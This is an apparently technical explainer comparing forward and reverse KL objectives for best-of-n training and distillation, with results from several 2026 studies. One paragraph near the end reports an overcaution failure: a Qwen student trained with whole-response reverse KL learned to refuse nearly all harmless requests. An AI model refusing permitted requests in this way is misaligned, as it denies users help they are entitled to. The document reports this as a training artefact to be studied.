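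Sessa and colleagues tested two ways of updating the anchor on Gemma 7B. One replaced it with the current policy every 50 steps, and the other moved its weights 2% of the way towards the policy at every step. Rewards rose equally fast, but the policy drifted significantly less from the reference with the gradual update. They attribute such gains to the lower variance of averaged weights. An optional KL penalty towards the anchor slowed the drift further and improved the trade-off between reward and drift on Gemma 2B.

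Because the anchor moves, training also has no fixed endpoint. KL from the reference grows roughly linearly, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Errors from one round can carry over into the next.

### Training on text the policy didn't write

Supervised training doesn't require estimating a quantile, but the compute needed to produce each winner grows with n, so developers usually keep reusing winners from π_ref while the policy changes.

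A successful run reduces this mismatch by moving the policy towards the distribution of the winners, and would remove it if the policy matched the target exactly. But the policy can make mistakes that the winners don't contain. After an odd word early in a response, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which can lead to further errors. Researchers call this exposure bias. The supervised loss doesn't measure it, because that loss only covers predictions within the winners.

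Two checks can distinguish errors during generation from overfitting. If the loss falls on the training winners but rises on winners from new prompts, the policy is overfitting. If the loss also falls on winners from new prompts but the quantiles of the policy's own responses don't improve, errors during generation are a more likely cause.

Reverse KL trains on the policy's own responses, so it penalises these mistakes directly. In practice, those responses can be slightly out of date. In the summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues ran four PPO passes over each batch, so the later passes used responses from an older policy. PPO's clipping setting of 0.2 limits this effect by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% within one batch.

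### Separating the direction from the source of the samples

Comparisons of forward and reverse KL usually change the source of the training text along with the direction of the divergence, so a difference in results could come from either. BOND's comparison of β = 0 with β = 1 has this problem too.

Distillation from a teacher model allows a cleaner test, because a developer can compute either forward or reverse KL between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, regardless of which model wrote the preceding text. Two of the four resulting combinations depart from the usual pairing of forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's.

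Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested all four on mathematics in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student and teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy and response length on the MATH500 benchmark after training on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The evaluation cut off responses at 8,192 tokens.

| Text written by | Direction | Accuracy, 4B teacher | Length | Accuracy, 8B teacher | Length |
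|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward KL | 42.1% | 6,257 | 41.6% | 1,962 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 43.5% | 7,951 | 43.8% | 7,669 |
| Student | Forward KL | 46.4% | 2,031 | 45.7% | 6,134 |
| Student | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 8,189 | 46.8% | 8,191 |

With the 4B teacher, the usual comparison of forward KL on the teacher's text with reverse KL on the student's text would favour reverse KL by 5.3 points. About four of those points come from whose text is used and only about one from the direction of the KL.

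The direction of the KL divergence affected stability more than the source of text did. In these long runs, with either source, reverse KL reduced the entropy of the student's next-token predictions almost to zero, and the student often wrote until it reached the length limit. Forward KL kept more entropy but wasn't perfectly stable, since the average lengths in the table range from about 2,000 to 6,300 tokens.

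Zhao and colleagues also mixed the two KL directions on the student's text. An equal mixture raised entropy but still led to very long responses. Only a mixture with most of its weight on forward KL kept lengths stable, and it lost little or no accuracy. BOND's β = 0.5 may therefore not be stable for long responses, since XSum summaries are a single sentence. Another remedy kept pure reverse KL but began with short texts and allowed longer ones only while entropy stayed above a threshold. With the 4B teacher, this raised mean accuracy over four benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.0% and cut the average length from 8,185 tokens to 2,688.

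In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found that whether the training text came from the student or the teacher had almost no effect on final accuracy. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with two learning rates and three seeds. The best average accuracy was 72% when training on the student's text and 73% when training on the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every combination of text source and learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

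They then varied the source gradually, sampling from blends of the two models. On arithmetic problems, forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL did well on text that resembled the student's and badly on text that resembled the teacher's. At the higher rate, it was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

Forward KL's gradient with respect to a token's logit can't exceed 1 in magnitude, while reverse KL's has no limit. Under reverse KL, a single token can dominate the update if the student gives it high probability and the teacher gives it almost none.

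Gradient clipping, which scales down any update above a set size, kept this under control. When Piskorz and colleagues removed it, reverse KL became much worse, while forward KL still worked at larger learning rates. In best-of-n training, the term (n−1) · log û creates a similar danger for low-ranked responses, so clipping is a sensible precaution there too.

On-policy text did help the arithmetic students on harder problems. In tests by Piskorz and colleagues, students trained on more student-like text scored 10 to 15 points higher under both directions. The source of the text had little effect on how much of their other abilities the students forgot. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

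The two studies differ on which direction gives higher accuracy. Their setups also differed in the learning rate, which was at least 20 times higher in the Llama experiments, and in the gap between teacher and student. Piskorz and colleagues first trained each teacher on the task to ensure it had knowledge the student lacked.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, give a reason this gap should matter. They prove that the reverse KL gradient can almost vanish even when the student and teacher differ greatly, so the student is slow to learn tokens to which it assigns low probability. In their test with programming interfaces that were newer than the student model, forward KL and a weighted sum of both directions transferred the teacher's knowledge, while reverse KL did so poorly. When the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did as well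 as forward KL or better.

A policy trained towards best-of-8 starts much closer to its target than a student that lacks knowledge, so this weakness of reverse KL should matter less. A developer can also test this setting directly instead of relying on the analogy. The forward KL gradient can be estimated from the policy's own responses by weighting each one by π_BoN(y)/π(y). Comparing that run with ordinary supervised training on winners would change where the training responses come from while keeping the same KL direction, although the weights would add noise and depend on estimated quantiles.

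### Sampled tokens and full distributions

Most of these distillation experiments used the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, but best-of-n training has only one token per position from each winning response, or a single log-quantile for a whole response.

Piskorz and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment with one sampled token per position. They drew the token from the teacher for forward KL and from the student for reverse KL. Forward KL again reached substantially higher accuracy and was less sensitive to the source of the text. This makes it less likely that forward KL's stability depends on using full distributions.

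Even this experiment gave reverse KL more information than best-of-n training does, because the teacher scored each sampled token separately. BOND and vBoN apply reverse KL to whole responses, so the update to an early token depends partly on how closely the student already matches the teacher in the text that follows. Strauss and colleagues call this a future agreement bias and show that it tends to make the student learn later positions before earlier ones.

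The bias can be severe. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with reverse KL on whole responses learned to refuse nearly all harmless requests in a safety dataset, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Students trained with token-level losses didn't have this problem.

In best-of-n training, the same bias initially favours safe openings over promising ones. Suppose one opening always leads to a response at the 60th percentile, while another leads to one at the 95th or the 5th with equal probability. The best-of-8 target weights each opening by the average of u⁷ over its completions, so it multiplies the risky opening's probability by a factor about 12 times as large as the safe one's. But the first reverse KL update depends on the average of log u, which is −0.51 for the safe opening and −1.52 for the risky one. Since the average over all reference responses is −1, the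 update makes the safe opening more likely and the risky one less likely.

Reverse KL training at first lowers the probability of the risky opening, and starts to raise it only once the policy has learned to finish that opening well. By then, the policy may rarely use the opening, and reverse KL is slow to make rare responses more likely. Supervised training on winners raises the probability of the risky opening from the first update, because more of the winners begin that way.
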